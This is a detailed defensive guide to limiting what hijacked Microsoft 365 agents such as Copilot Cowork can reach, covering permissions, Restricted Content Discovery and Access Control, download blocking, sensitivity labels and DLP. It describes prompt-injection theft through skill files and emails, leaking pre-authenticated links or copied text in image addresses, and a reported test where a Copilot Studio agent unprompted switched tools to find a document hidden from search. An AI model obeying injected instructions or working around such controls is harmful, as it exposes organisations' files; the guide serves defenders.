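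Nobody can use Cowork until the organisation enables usage-based billing. Administrators can then make it available to everybody, chosen groups or nobody. *Control 4.15*, an unofficial guide to governing Cowork, lists everybody as the default and recommends starting with an approved pilot group. If a company limits Cowork to 100 of its 1,000 employees, an attacker has a tenth as many Cowork users to target, but each hijacked agent can reach as much as before. The company reduces its risk most by leaving out people with unusually broad access, though they may also be the people who most want to use Cowork.

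PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), written in May during the preview, listed three ways to block Cowork entirely. The most direct is to set the agent's availability to "blocked". Switching off Anthropic as a supplier of AI models may not be enough, because Cowork now also offers OpenAI's GPT 5.5. The third, staying out of Microsoft's preview programme, no longer helps because Cowork is on general release.

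Plugins are packages that add skills and connections to other services. Microsoft's *Manage plugins for Copilot Cowork* describes how administrators can offer a plugin to everyone, limit it to certain groups, block it, or have the plugin system turned off for the whole tenant. PromptArmor recommends at least blocking plugins that can change data in outside services. Employees with the right permissions can upload plugins that haven't passed Microsoft's checks, so administrators need to restrict uploads as well.

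Blocking plugins wouldn't have prevented the theft that PromptArmor demonstrated, because Cowork loads skill files from an employee's OneDrive without a plugin. PromptArmor advises organisations to require an administrator's approval before employees use custom skills, and to forbid employees from turning off approval prompts. Both rules work only if staff follow them.

Browser use deserves as much attention as plugins. Cowork can carry out tasks on websites in Microsoft Edge using the employee's existing sign-ins. If Priya is signed in to a supplier's ordering system, Cowork may be able to use it, even though it isn't part of Microsoft 365. Administrators can turn this feature off or limit the sites Cowork may visit. This removes many of the places outside Microsoft 365 where a hijacked agent could act, but it leaves Priya's files exposed to the agent.

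### Permissions that no agent may hold

Organisations that build or buy agents can give them identities through Microsoft Entra Agent ID. Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* describes the system after its general release on 1 May 2026. Each agent identity has a sponsor, a person responsible for it, and administrators can disable the identity. An agent can also have a user account, with a mailbox and access to Teams.

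Microsoft refuses to let these agents hold certain permissions, even if an administrator wants to grant them. According to Microsoft, they include:

- **User.ReadWrite.All**, which gives full control of all user accounts.
- **Application.ReadWrite.All**, which allows an app to manage all other apps.
- **RoleManagement.ReadWrite.All**, which includes control over who holds which role.
- **Directory.AccessAsUser.All**, which opens the organisation's directory with the signed-in user's access.

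A hijacked agent can't use a permission that it can't be granted. The January 2026 version of Microsoft's longer list also includes Files.Read.All and Sites.Read.All. Blocks are listed separately for delegated and application permissions, so a developer has to check the type that an agent needs. If the application permission is unavailable, the developer has to use a narrower one, such as Sites.Selected.

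Microsoft's blocks on agent permissions have gaps. For Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), a researcher tried to assign 1,041 permissions from 79 services to agent identities. Microsoft's system blocked 97 and allowed 944. Most permissions don't give control of a tenant, but the researcher classed six of the allowed Graph permissions as dangerous. One of them, Application.ReadUpdate.All, allows some of the same sensitive changes as the blocked Application.ReadWrite.All. The product was changing quickly during the roughly two weeks of testing, so Microsoft may since have blocked some of the six.

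An agent can also gain power through the roles it is assigned. Microsoft prevents agents from becoming Global Administrators or User Administrators, and states that they can hold only "lower privileged roles (such as a reader role)". But its list of permitted roles includes SharePoint Administrator, Exchange Administrator and Global Reader. A SharePoint Administrator manages every site in the tenant and can make itself a site owner. An Exchange Administrator can give an account access to other people's mailboxes. A Global Reader can't change anything, but it can see how the organisation has configured its services, which would help an attacker plan what to do next.

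An agent has these roles only if an administrator assigns them. An administrator might give the tenant-wide SharePoint role to an agent that tidies up old sites because the job seems to require it, but write access to selected sites would be much safer. With the tenant-wide role, one document containing injected instructions could put every site at risk, despite the permissions that Microsoft blocks.

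### One credential for many agents

Agent identities have no passwords or certificates of their own. Each belongs to a blueprint, a template that holds the credentials for every agent created from it. When an agent needs access, its software uses the blueprint's credential to obtain a token for that agent, then exchanges that token for one that works with Graph or another service.

Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (June 2026) criticises this arrangement because whoever controls the blueprint controls all its agents. According to Datadog, a blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities per tenant, whereas an app in Microsoft's older system had one. If an organisation creates separate agents for personnel files, invoices and contracts from the same blueprint, each may have narrow permissions, but a thief with the blueprint's credential could use all three sets.

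The number can be higher than Datadog suggests. Microsoft says the limit of 250 applies only to other companies' platforms that create agents using application permissions. Its own Copilot Studio and Foundry, a service for developing AI applications, are exempt.

An injected email doesn't by itself give an attacker the blueprint's credential. The attacker would have to steal it or gain control of an account that can add a new one. If a developer has saved the credential in a file that an agent can read, an injected email could get the agent to reveal it. For blueprints in regular use, Microsoft recommends a managed identity, which lets software obtain tokens without storing a password.

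Microsoft does not appear to have answered Datadog publicly, but it addresses part of the problem by telling developers to use separate blueprints for agents run by different teams or on different platforms. For some designs, it also describes agent identities that last only as long as a task. The shared credential has advantages too. Datadog acknowledges that an attacker can't take over an agent by adding a password to that agent's own account, and disabling a blueprint stops all its agents from signing in. An organisation can keep most of these advantages and reduce the risk by creating a blueprint for each group of agents with similar access.

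This doesn't solve the problem for agents from other companies. A supplier that publishes a blueprint also holds its credential, which the customer can't see or replace. A break-in at the supplier can expose its agents in every customer's tenant. In July, Datadog Security Labs advised organisations to create their own version of the blueprint where possible, and otherwise to treat any permission they give the agent as a permission given to the supplier.

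Blueprints can also hide how much access an agent has. According to *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), an agent identity can't ask an employee for consent, so an administrator has to approve its delegated permissions in advance. The administrator can approve them once on the blueprint, and all the blueprint's agents inherit them. Compass Security found that these inherited permissions don't appear when somebody inspects the agent identity through Graph. An administrator who checks only the agent may conclude that it has almost no access.

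The people who manage blueprints need as much scrutiny as the agents. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* (2026) describes a flaw that let holders of the Agent ID Administrator role take over app accounts unrelated to agents. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Entra ID’s New AI Agent Roles Could Be Abused* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on 9 April 2026. The Agent ID Administrator role still gives full control of blueprints by design. In Compass Security's tests the AI Administrator role did too, and Microsoft lists it among the roles that agents may hold. An agent with the AI Administrator role could add a credential to another agent's blueprint, so organisations should reserve the role for a few people and never give it to an agent.

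## How can an organisation reduce what employees, and so their agents, can reach?

Customers can't narrow Cowork's own permissions, so the obvious first step is to remove access that nobody meant to give employees. *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents* (Minasyan, 2025) attributes most oversharing inside organisations to configuration problems rather than bad intent.

### How oversharing builds up

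Suppose a team of 12 in Priya's company of 1,000 employees sets up a SharePoint site to plan a reorganisation, and the site grows to 5,000 files. A few small shortcuts can expose these files to the whole company without anyone intending it.

The person who creates a site may set its privacy to public, which lets every colleague open it. A team member who wants to share a folder with a dozen people may pick the built-in group "Everyone except external users" to avoid typing their names. That group includes every internal account, so anyone who joins the company later can open the folder too.

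Sharing links are another cause. A link can work for specific people, for everyone in the organisation or for anyone. If the broadest kind is the default, employees will create such links without thinking.

A file normally inherits its permissions from its site. When somebody shares one file differently, it stops inheriting them and keeps its own list of who has access. If the site's owner later removes a group from the site, that group may still have access to the file. Group memberships also go out of date. A planner who moves to the sales department may stay in the planning group for years because nobody reviews the list.

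These mistakes caused trouble long before AI agents. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* gives the example of Delve, an earlier Microsoft app that drew employees' attention to sensitive documents that careless permissions already let them open. Copilot is even better at finding such documents.

An agent can search everything its user has permission to open, so its answers can include a salary list that nobody has looked at in years. An attacker who has hijacked the agent also chooses what it searches for.

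### How much is overshared?

Evidence of how common oversharing is remains mostly anecdotal. Bargury told John that Zenity, which sells security for agents, has seen "many cases" of agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't have had it, but he gave no number. Microsoft, which also sells tools for dealing with oversharing, calls it one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot. These statements don't show what share of a particular company's files is exposed, but the company can find that out from its own permission reports.

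The number of people who can open a file matters as much as the number of files each person can open. While the reorganisation site is open to everyone, an attacker can reach it through any of the company's 1,000 employees. In the earlier example, an attacker who sent 1,000 malicious emails could expect to hijack about four agents. If every employee uses such an agent and the four belong to random employees, all four can read the site. Once only the 12 planners have access, the chance that at least one of the four can read it falls to about 5 per cent. The real benefit may be smaller, because an attacker who knows who the planners are can target them directly.

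### Finding and removing the excess

Most of Microsoft's tools for this clean-up are in a package called SharePoint Advanced Management. An organisation gets the features it needs for Copilot once at least one employee has a Copilot licence. Organisations without a licence can buy the package separately.

An organisation can start by using data access governance reports to find its most exposed sites. Microsoft's *Data access governance reports for SharePoint sites* describes two kinds. Snapshot reports show who has access on the day an administrator runs them, and activity reports show where employees shared content in the past 28 days. One snapshot report identifies the sites with the broadest access, such as those open to thousands of users or to "Everyone except external users". Another lists every site a particular person can access, so an administrator could run it for Priya to see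 which sites her agent can reach.

According to Ke and Minasyan (2026), in *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the organisation-wide report covers about a million sites. It counts each person once, even if they have access through several groups. Customers who have Microsoft's E5 licence but not SharePoint Advanced Management get only the activity reports, for up to 10,000 sites. They would see recent changes, such as a link created last week, but not older ones, such as a group added in 2019.

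Microsoft's data protection suite, Purview, also runs a weekly risk assessment of the 100 most active SharePoint sites. Minasyan explains that the assessment counts the sensitive files on each site, checks whether they have sensitivity labels, and looks for links that anyone, or everyone in the organisation, can open. It also shows how many people use each site, which helps an administrator judge how many need access.

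Choosing sites by activity misses inactive ones. The reorganisation site will drop out of the top 100 once the planning is over, but an agent will still be able to search it as easily as a busy one. Administrators can run custom assessments of particular sites or users, and these assessments should include old sites that hold personnel, legal or financial files.

An administrator can see that 1,000 people have access to a site but may not know which 12 need it. The next step is therefore to request a site access review, in which the site's owner checks the permissions, down to individual files. This works only if the site has an owner who responds. Microsoft's tools can detect sites that are inactive or have no owner, and archive them or make them read-only if nobody takes responsibility for them. A hijacked agent can't change files on a read-only site but can still steal them, so archiving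 is better for sensitive material that nobody uses.

The owner or administrator then makes the site private, removes groups that are too broad, deletes unnecessary links and takes former team members off the list. Files with their own permissions need separate attention. Microsoft's *Data access governance reports* explains how to list individual items shared with "Everyone except external users" or "Everyone". Since March 2026, administrators have also been able to use Purview's risk assessments to remove sharing links from individual files, according to Microsoft's *Purview DSPM’s Data Risk Assessments now support item-level investigation and remediation* (2026). Unless the organisation also makes its default sharing links narrower, employees will soon create new links that are just as broad.

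In November 2026 Microsoft announced the general release of an AI agent for SharePoint administrators. They can ask it to find overshared sites and get a prioritised list to review.

### Closing a site or only hiding it

A company with thousands of sites can't review them all at once. In the meantime, it can use Restricted Access Control (RAC) to block everyone outside named groups from the worst ones, or use Restricted Content Discovery (RCD) only to hide their content.

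To use RAC on the reorganisation site, an administrator names a group containing the 12 planners. Employees can then open a file only if they belong to that group and have permission for the file. The other 988 employees lose access, even if they have an old link or a file's own permissions still include them. Ke and Minasyan state that the restriction also applies to Copilot.

A site can have up to 10 such groups, according to Microsoft. Membership can also depend on details in an employee's account, such as their department, which would remove the planner who moved to sales if the company keeps its records up to date. But several things can weaken the protection:

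- On a site that already belongs to a Microsoft 365 group, that group is the default choice. If its membership is out of date, RAC lets the wrong people in.
- Private and shared channels in Teams have their own sites, and an administrator has to restrict each one separately.
- External participants in a shared channel are exempt from the restriction and keep whatever access the site's ordinary permissions give them.

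By default, members can still share files with colleagues outside the group. Those colleagues can't open the files, but the sharing may cause confusion. An administrator can block it.

RAC originally took effect only when somebody tried to open a site or file. Employees outside the group could still see a file in search results if they had direct permission to it, and a title such as "Redundancies in the Leeds office" can reveal a secret even to someone who can't open the document. Microsoft (2026) announced on 15 July that search would apply the restriction too, and planned to complete the change by the end of that month.

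When an administrator turns on RCD for a site, SharePoint marks every file there in the search index, and Copilot and organisation-wide search skip the marked files. The files stay in the index so that legal searches and automatic labelling continue to work. All 1,000 employees can still open the reorganisation files if they know where to find them.

This makes RCD useful when an administrator knows that a site is too open but not yet who needs it, because nobody loses access by mistake. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes it as a way to gain time to review permissions, and warns that overuse makes Copilot's answers worse. An administrator can let the people who run each site turn the setting on and off if they record a reason.

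RCD can't cover OneDrive, so it doesn't hide Priya's own 3,000 files or anything colleagues have shared with her from their OneDrives. Microsoft's *Restrict access to a user's OneDrive content to people in a group* describes how to restrict an individual OneDrive with RAC instead. RCD can take over a week to become fully effective on a SharePoint site with more than 500,000 items, and Copilot may still find some of the files until then. RCD also doesn't block searches within the site or stop Copilot in Word from summarising an open document.

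### The exception for recently used files

Until the summer of 2026, Copilot and search could still find a file on a site restricted by RCD if the user had recently viewed, edited or shared it. These are often the files an attacker wants most. In PromptArmor's demonstration in May, the hijacked Cowork looked for recently edited files, so RCD would probably not have hidden the ones the victim had been working on.

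Microsoft (2026) announced on 14 July that it would end this exception and remove Copilot buttons and AI menus from restricted sites. Customers didn't need to do anything. Microsoft expected to finish by the end of July, but on 4 August Microsoft (2026) moved the expected date to late September.

Microsoft does not appear to have confirmed that it finished deploying the change. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) reported in August that deployment was under way. On 22 September Juan Carlos González Martín published a video of the new behaviour, described in Pasión por la tecnología's *Como RCD afecta a Microsoft 365 Copilot y Copilot en SharePoint!* (2026). The video is good evidence that some customers had the change by then, but it doesn't show that all of them did.

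An administrator can test whether Copilot finds recently used files on a restricted site by putting a document containing an unusual word there, waiting for RCD to take effect, opening and editing the document, and then asking Copilot about the word. The document should belong to someone else because, according to Microsoft's older instructions, users can also find files they own on restricted sites. The July announcement mentions only recently used files, so it is unclear whether the exception for owners remains.

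### The end of Restricted SharePoint Search

Some organisations still depend on an older setting, Restricted SharePoint Search, which hides every site except those on an approved list. The list can contain at most 100 sites, according to Collab365's *Microsoft ends Restricted SharePoint Search in January 2027*. RCD, by contrast, hides only the sites an administrator selects. Neither setting changes who may open a file.

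Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026) announced that the feature would stop working after 31 January 2027, with no extensions. No new organisations have been able to turn it on since 31 July 2026. Microsoft won't transfer settings to RCD, and content that the feature hid may become discoverable again. In *Copilot Search i SharePoint och OneDrive* (2026), Mats Warnolf AB gives Swedish administrators the same warning.

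A company with 2,000 sites and 100 on the approved list currently hides the other 1,900. To keep them all hidden after the switch, it would have to turn on RCD for each one. It would do better to use the permission reports to find the sites that are too open, and to start with the largest because those take longest to update. Berry (2026), in *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027*, adds that some organisations may need extra licences, since ordinary SharePoint plans include the old feature but not RCD.

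### What if the hijacked agent already has the file's address?

Hiding a file from organisation-wide search helps only if a hijacked agent has to search for it. An agent that reads Priya's email may find the file's address in an old message from a colleague. An attacker who once worked for the company might remember the address and include it in the injected instructions. In either case, the agent can request the file directly.

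Microsoft Graph then applies the two checks described earlier. RCD doesn't change Priya's permissions, so it shouldn't cause Graph to refuse the request. RAC should cause a refusal if she is outside the permitted groups, because she no longer has the right to open the file. The table shows what should happen when an agent working under Priya's account looks for a file on the reorganisation site, according to Microsoft's descriptions of the settings.

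| Protection on the site | Agent has to search for the file | Agent already has the file's address |
|---|---|---|
| None, site open to everyone | Finds it | Can open it |
| Priya's permission removed | Doesn't find it | Can't open it |
| RAC, Priya outside the permitted groups | Doesn't find it, once the July 2026 change applies | Can't open it |
| RAC, Priya in a permitted group | Finds it | Can open it |
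| RCD, Priya still has permission | Doesn't find it through Copilot or organisation-wide search, but may find it within the site | Can open it |
| Restricted SharePoint Search, site not on the list | Doesn't find it through Copilot or organisation-wide search | Can open it |

An agent may not need the file's exact address. In *Restricted Content Discovery Hides Files. It Doesn’t Stop Your Agents*, Heil (2026) describes how Julian Kusenberg and Tomislav Karafilov tested RCD on a site with two Word documents, using an account that had full access to them. When they searched for a distinctive word from the documents, neither organisation-wide search nor Copilot Chat found anything.

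They then asked an agent built in Copilot Studio about the same word, having set up the site as one of its knowledge sources. The agent searched by keyword and by meaning, tried some variations and found nothing. Without being told to try another method, it switched to a tool for filtering files by their properties, listed the site's files by date and found the hidden document, which it read and summarised.

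The agent didn't exceed the account's permissions, so RCD worked as a limit on search but didn't block access. Administrators could easily expect it to do both. Minasyan wrote in 2025 that they could use RCD to "block the entire site from Copilot or Agent processing regardless of access permissions". The test shows that RCD doesn't do this for every agent. But the test covered only one tenant and two documents, and the agent was already connected to the site, so it doesn't show that a general assistant like Cowork would find the file in the same way.

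Office 365 for IT Pros considers RCD one of the most important controls for introducing Copilot, while Heil recommends fixing permissions and using RAC for sites that must stay closed. The right choice depends partly on the threat. RCD is a good way to stop Copilot from accidentally showing an employee a layoff plan. But an attacker can give an agent an address or tell it to keep looking, so the most sensitive sites need RAC or a proper clean-up of permissions.

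RAC can't help if the hijacked agent belongs to one of the 12 planners, who need access to the files for their work. Neither setting applies to copies outside the site. If a planner has emailed the reorganisation plan to Priya, her agent can find it in her mailbox, however the administrator restricts the site.

Microsoft's instructions for RCD and RAC don't mention Cowork, so it is unclear whether Cowork can list the files on a site that RCD has hidden, or open one using an address in an email. The RAC instructions refer to users and groups but don't explain what happens to an agent with its own identity and application permissions. They also don't cover pre-authenticated download links that an agent obtained before the restriction took effect. Other companies' assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, need separate tests because they may fetch files differently.

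An administrator can answer the questions about Cowork by testing it with a harmless document. Someone who has permission to open the document should first ask Cowork to find it by topic on a site with RCD, then give Cowork the address and ask for a summary. They should repeat both requests on a site with RAC, using an account outside the permitted groups. If Cowork can summarise the document there, the administrator shouldn't rely on RAC to protect that site from a hijacked agent.

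## What does blocking file downloads prevent?

The 12 planners need the files on the reorganisation site, so Restricted Access Control has to allow them and their agents in. With SharePoint's block download policy, an administrator can let the planners read the files but stop them from taking copies. The policy should also stop their agents from obtaining pre-authenticated download links, the kind Cowork leaked in PromptArmor's demonstration.

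### How a pre-authenticated download link works

When an app requests a file, Microsoft Graph first checks the app's permission and the user's rights. It then returns a "302 Found" response with a temporary link to the file. The app uses the link to download the file without sending its access token again. Microsoft requires no authentication at this last step, so an attacker who has the link doesn't need Priya's password, phone or company laptop.

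An app can also request the download address without downloading the file, because Graph lists the address among the file's properties. Microsoft offers this for apps that run in a web browser, where security rules can prevent the redirect. But it also lets a hijacked agent steal a 300-page contract without reading it. The agent only has to leak the download address, which fits in an image URL where the contract's text would not.

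Microsoft warns developers that the links might expire within minutes, and elsewhere gives their lifetime as one hour. Even a few minutes is enough if the attacker's server opens each link as soon as it arrives. Microsoft also says that removing a user's permission might not cancel a link immediately, so an administrator who notices the theft may be unable to stop it that way.

The short lifetime gives some protection in the Cowork case, because the links reached the attacker only when the employee opened the Teams message. If a scheduled task sent the message on Friday evening and the employee first opened it on Monday, the links would have expired days earlier. Text copied from a file would still be useful to the attacker.

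In May 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced a Graph request that returns a file directly, without using one of these links, and listed better security among its benefits. The request was still in beta in November 2025, when a developer asked in *can't use contentStream API* (Padovan, 2025) why it rejected a token that worked for ordinary downloads. Developers who use it can keep download links out of the material their agent handles, but a hijacked agent that can make its own Graph requests could still get a link the old way.

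### Settings and exemptions

Microsoft includes the block download policy in the SharePoint features that come with a Copilot licence. An administrator turns it on for a site with a command in PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool:

`Set-SPOSite -Identity <SiteURL> -BlockDownloadPolicy $true`

When downloads are blocked, people can use the site's files only in a browser. According to Microsoft, they also can't move files to other SharePoint sites, even through automation tools such as Power Automate. Without that restriction, a hijacked agent might move a file to an unprotected site and get a link to it there.

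The same command works for an individual employee's OneDrive, but it can't be applied to the whole organisation at once. If an administrator blocked downloads from sites holding 2,000 of the 40,000 files Priya may open, her agent could still obtain links to the other 38,000, including the 3,000 in her own OneDrive. To protect every OneDrive in a company of 1,000 employees, the administrator would have to apply the setting 1,000 times, presumably with a script.

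O365Reports describes two ways to block downloads from all SharePoint sites: a Conditional Access policy and SharePoint's own controls for unmanaged devices (those the company doesn't administer). The SharePoint controls would probably do little against an agent whose user works on a company laptop.

Administrators can exempt a site's owners or the members of named groups from the block download policy. These exemptions need care because an agent working under an exempt person's account can probably obtain links too. If the planning site's owner is exempt and uses Cowork, an attacker who hijacks the owner's agent could take every file on the site. An administrator can also make the site read-only, which should stop agents working for ordinary members from changing its files.

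Administrators can also apply the policy by sensitivity label, but only by the label of a site. PromptArmor recommends this version as a way "to block based on a sensitivity label", which a reader could easily take to mean the labels on individual files, but Microsoft describes it as attaching the policy to a site's label. If a company turns it on for the label "Highly Confidential", the policy covers every file on a site with that label, including unlabeled files. It does not protect a salary list that carries the label but sits on an ordinary site. An earlier version of Microsoft's instructions, *Block download policy for SharePoint sites and OneDrive*, shows that administrators can exempt groups from the label version too.

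### What the policy would have changed in the Cowork theft

If the policy had covered all the victim's files, Cowork should have failed to obtain the links, and the Teams message would have given the attacker nothing to download. PromptArmor recommends the policy for this reason but doesn't report repeating the attack with it turned on. Microsoft says users can't reach the content through apps, which also suggests the policy would block the links, but its instructions for the policy don't mention Graph or pre-authenticated links.

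An attacker who expected the policy could write a different injection. The table lists what a hijacked agent might try against a file on a protected site.

| What the agent tries | Does the policy stop it? |
|---|---|
| Obtain a download link to the file | Yes, according to PromptArmor, unless the user is exempt |
| Move the file to another SharePoint site and obtain a link there | Yes, according to Microsoft |
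| Copy text from the file into a message or an image address | Not if the agent can read the file |
| Copy text into a new file in OneDrive and obtain a link to that | Not if the agent can read the file and the OneDrive has no such policy |
| Download the file under its own identity, with application permissions | No, because Microsoft exempts such apps |

Copying text is harder for the attacker than leaking a link. The agent has to read the file, choose what to take and fit it into the message, and it may miss images or parts of a large spreadsheet. The policy therefore protects a database of 5,000 customers better than it protects a password or a bid price, either of which fits easily into an image address.

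A hijacked agent could get round the limit on length by collecting text from several protected documents in a new file and leaking a single link to it. Microsoft states that Cowork stores the files it creates in the user's OneDrive and SharePoint. An organisation that blocks downloads from a sensitive site should therefore consider blocking them from its users' OneDrives too. Those users could still work on their OneDrive files in the browser, but they could not print them, sync them or open them in the desktop versions of Word and Excel.

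The exemption for apps that run under their own identity ("app-only" mode, in Microsoft's terms) exists for software such as virus scanners and the crawlers that build search indexes. Cowork doesn't qualify, because it uses the employee's credentials. But an agent that a company has built with application permissions should qualify, so it could still download files from a protected site. The company has to limit such an agent through its Graph permissions instead.

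### Does the policy also stop Copilot from reading the files?

Whether the policy prevents the theft of text depends on whether Copilot can still use the files for grounding, and the sources disagree about this. PromptArmor wrote in its May 2026 guide to Cowork that Copilot "can still ground on content" from a protected site but can't retrieve a download link. The guide didn't describe a test of this.

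Tony Redmond, who has written about Microsoft's products since the 1990s, came to a different conclusion in Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways*, an undated article from around late 2024, judging by the announcements it discusses. He noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot reported some files as protected even though they had no sensitivity label, and after testing he traced this to the block download policy on their sites. Copilot could find the files but couldn't process them further. The policy appeared to him to remove the right to extract content, which a sensitivity label can also withhold. He reports the same effect when Conditional Access blocks SharePoint files on unmanaged devices.

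Redmond's account is better evidence than PromptArmor's, because he reports what happened when he tried it. But he tested Copilot's chat more than a year before Cowork's release, and Microsoft may have changed how Copilot reads files since. Different agents can also behave differently on the same site. In the test Heil described, a Copilot Studio agent found a document that Copilot Chat had missed.

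An agent might also be able to read a protected file without downloading it. Search crawlers are exempt, so the file's text can still enter the search index, and an agent might get passages from there. Redmond's results suggest that Copilot's chat didn't do this in 2024, or that something prevented it from using what it found.

Microsoft doesn't appear to have settled the question. In their April 2026 presentation, Ke and Minasyan say that Copilot respects Restricted Access Control, but they list download blocking without explaining its effect on Copilot. A month later, Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* reported tests of how Copilot and three competing assistants handled SharePoint files. The tests covered permissions, sensitivity labels, data loss prevention and both site restrictions, but not download blocking. No newer public test appears to cover it.

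Until someone tests whether blocking downloads also stops AI agents from reading files, a security team should assume that a hijacked agent can still read files on a protected site. A manager deciding where to use the policy should instead assume that Copilot may stop summarising those files for the people who work with them.

### A test that would settle it

Microsoft's method in that comparison was to give every assistant the same request, to summarise a named file, with a link to it. An administrator could adapt this to download blocking:

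1. Create two SharePoint sites and put a short Word document on each. The documents should have no sensitivity label, and each should contain a different invented figure, such as a budget of £48,317 for a project that doesn't exist. The figures shouldn't appear in the titles.
2. Choose an account that can open both documents but isn't an owner of either site or a member of an exempt group.
3. Using that account, ask Copilot Chat and Cowork to summarise each document and give the figure. Wait until both can do this for both documents.
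4. Turn on the block download policy for one site, confirm in a browser that the download option has gone, and repeat the requests.
5. Request a download link for each document directly from Graph, using the same account. Try any link that comes back in a browser where nobody has signed in.

The invented figures matter because Copilot can produce a convincing answer without reading the file. When Redmond asked it about a document whose label blocked access, it wrote a "general overview" that contained none of the document's main points. The wait in step 3 matters too, because Redmond at first thought a label had hidden some new documents from Copilot, when in fact Microsoft hadn't indexed them yet.

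Step 5 calls Graph directly because Cowork might refuse to fetch a link for reasons unrelated to the policy. That refusal would look like a successful block, even though a better-written injection might get past it.

| Copilot or Cowork gives the figure from the protected site | Graph returns a working link | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | PromptArmor is right, and a hijacked agent can still leak text |
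| No | No | Redmond's finding still holds, and the policy blocks both routes |
| No | Yes | The agent can't read the file but could still give it away |
| Yes | Yes | The policy doesn't protect the file from a hijacked agent |

The third result is possible because Redmond tested whether Copilot could process the files but didn't report trying to obtain links. If Copilot Chat and Cowork give different results, the administrator should use Cowork's result to judge the risk from Cowork. An organisation with its own agents should repeat the test with each one, including any that use application permissions, since those should still be able to download the file.

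## How do sensitivity labels keep an agent from reading a file?

A hijacked agent may still be able to read a file and copy out its text when downloads are blocked. Sensitivity labels can stop the agent from reading the file, but applying a label such as "Highly Confidential" is often not enough, because a label on its own only classifies the file and perhaps adds a footer. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* warns that without further policies, Copilot and agents process every document the user can open, whatever its classification.

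*Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) describes an analyst who can read a SharePoint library because somebody added a project group to it three years ago. The library holds board papers labelled Highly Confidential. When the analyst asks Copilot about the latest quarter, Copilot summarises the papers, because the analyst has permission to read them and nothing connects the label to Copilot.

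An organisation has four ways to make a label restrict an agent: two kinds of encryption, a data loss prevention (DLP) rule, and a little-known setting in the label itself.

### Encryption that lets people read but not copy

A label that encrypts a file also determines what each authorised person may do with it. Copilot can use the text only if the user has both the VIEW right (to open the file) and the EXTRACT right (to copy from it). According to Microsoft, Copilot won't summarise a file for a user who has only VIEW, though it can still provide a link to it. Copilot also doesn't work in Word when that user has the file open.

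Suppose the 12 planners in Priya's company label their redundancy plan so that they can view it but not copy from it. Their agents should then be unable to read it. Blocking the agents this way also stops the planners from copying and pasting, because Copilot has no rights of its own and checks the user's.

Administrators can easily get this wrong because the default permission level for an encrypting label, Editor, includes EXTRACT, so an agent can read a file even when it is properly encrypted. To check a document, somebody can open it in the Windows version of an Office app, add "Permissions" to the status bar and see whether "Copy" is set to Yes or No. In Outlook, the "Do Not Forward" option withholds EXTRACT, while "Encrypt-Only" grants it.

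The person who encrypts a file always keeps full rights to it. If one planner encrypts the redundancy plan, the other 11 planners' agents can't read it, but her agent can. So an attacker who wants the plan would do best to target her.

Microsoft lists other gaps. Copilot in the Edge browser can use encrypted text from the open tab even if the user lacks EXTRACT, unless the organisation also uses DLP in Edge. Cowork can also carry out tasks in Edge, but it is unclear whether the same exception applies to it. An older SharePoint setting that stops people copying text doesn't restrict Copilot, because SharePoint applies it only when somebody downloads the file.

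Encryption also protects a file after it leaves the organisation. If the files in PromptArmor's demonstration had carried an encrypting label, the attacker should have received copies that only authorised people could open. This protection doesn't depend on withholding EXTRACT, so even a label with the default Editor rights would have helped against the stolen download links. That label would not have helped if Cowork had read the files and leaked their text.

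An organisation can protect its most sensitive files with Double Key Encryption, which requires one key held by Microsoft and another held by the organisation. Copilot and agents can't access these files, even when a user has one open. The organisation has to run its own key service, so the method suits a small number of files better than a whole department's work.

### Encryption with permissions that users set

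An administrator can also set up a label so that the employee who applies it decides who may open the file. Microsoft calls these user-defined permissions. As Redmond explains in Practical 365, SharePoint can't work out who has access to such a file, so it doesn't index the file's text. Copilot's searches therefore can't find or use that text.

This is useful against an attacker who tells an agent to search for anything about redundancies. But Microsoft says Copilot can still read such a file if the user has EXTRACT and either has the file open in an Office app or refers to it directly by typing "/" in a prompt. Microsoft doesn't explain whether an agent could do the same with a file address in a malicious email.

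The sources conflict about a third situation, in which an administrator applies a label with user-defined permissions to a SharePoint library so that files keep their SharePoint permissions after somebody downloads them. Microsoft's general guidance on Copilot says that Copilot can access these files if the user has EXTRACT, while *Configure SharePoint with a sensitivity label to extend permissions to downloaded documents* says that Copilot can link to them but won't summarise them. Until an organisation has tested this, it should assume that an agent may be able to read the files.

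The library label may still be worth using, because people without access to the original can't open a downloaded copy, wherever they store it. Users also can't move the files to another site. Microsoft doesn't mention pre-authenticated download links here, but if the protection covers them, a thief who opened one would get a file that only the site's members could read. The label also applies to unlabeled files already in the library.

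### DLP rules for Copilot

To keep text from their agents with encryption, the planners gave up the ability to copy it themselves. A DLP rule avoids this because it restricts Copilot without changing the employee's rights. In Purview, an administrator creates a policy that stops Copilot from processing files and emails with the labels they select. Redmond found that DLP does this by removing Copilot's right to extract the text, much like withholding EXTRACT from Copilot alone.

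Microsoft's default DLP policy for Copilot doesn't stop it from reading labelled files. The policy looks for sensitive information in users' prompts, not for labels on files, according to Microsoft's *Learn about the default data loss prevention policy*. It also starts in simulation mode, which only logs what the policy finds. The rule for labelled files requires Microsoft's E5 licence or an equivalent add-on, according to Bertram, so some companies that pay for Copilot can't use it.

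Even a correctly configured rule has gaps. In its April 2026 instructions, Microsoft lists these:

- **Older emails.** The rule covers only emails sent on or after 1 January 2025, so Copilot can still use confidential messages from before then.
- **Calendar invitations.** The rule doesn't cover them.
- **Uploaded files.** DLP can't scan a file that an employee uploads with a prompt.

A change to a DLP rule can also take up to four hours to reach Copilot. The rules don't cover every agent. Channel Agent, which answers questions in Teams channels, can summarise labelled files that a rule blocks for Copilot.

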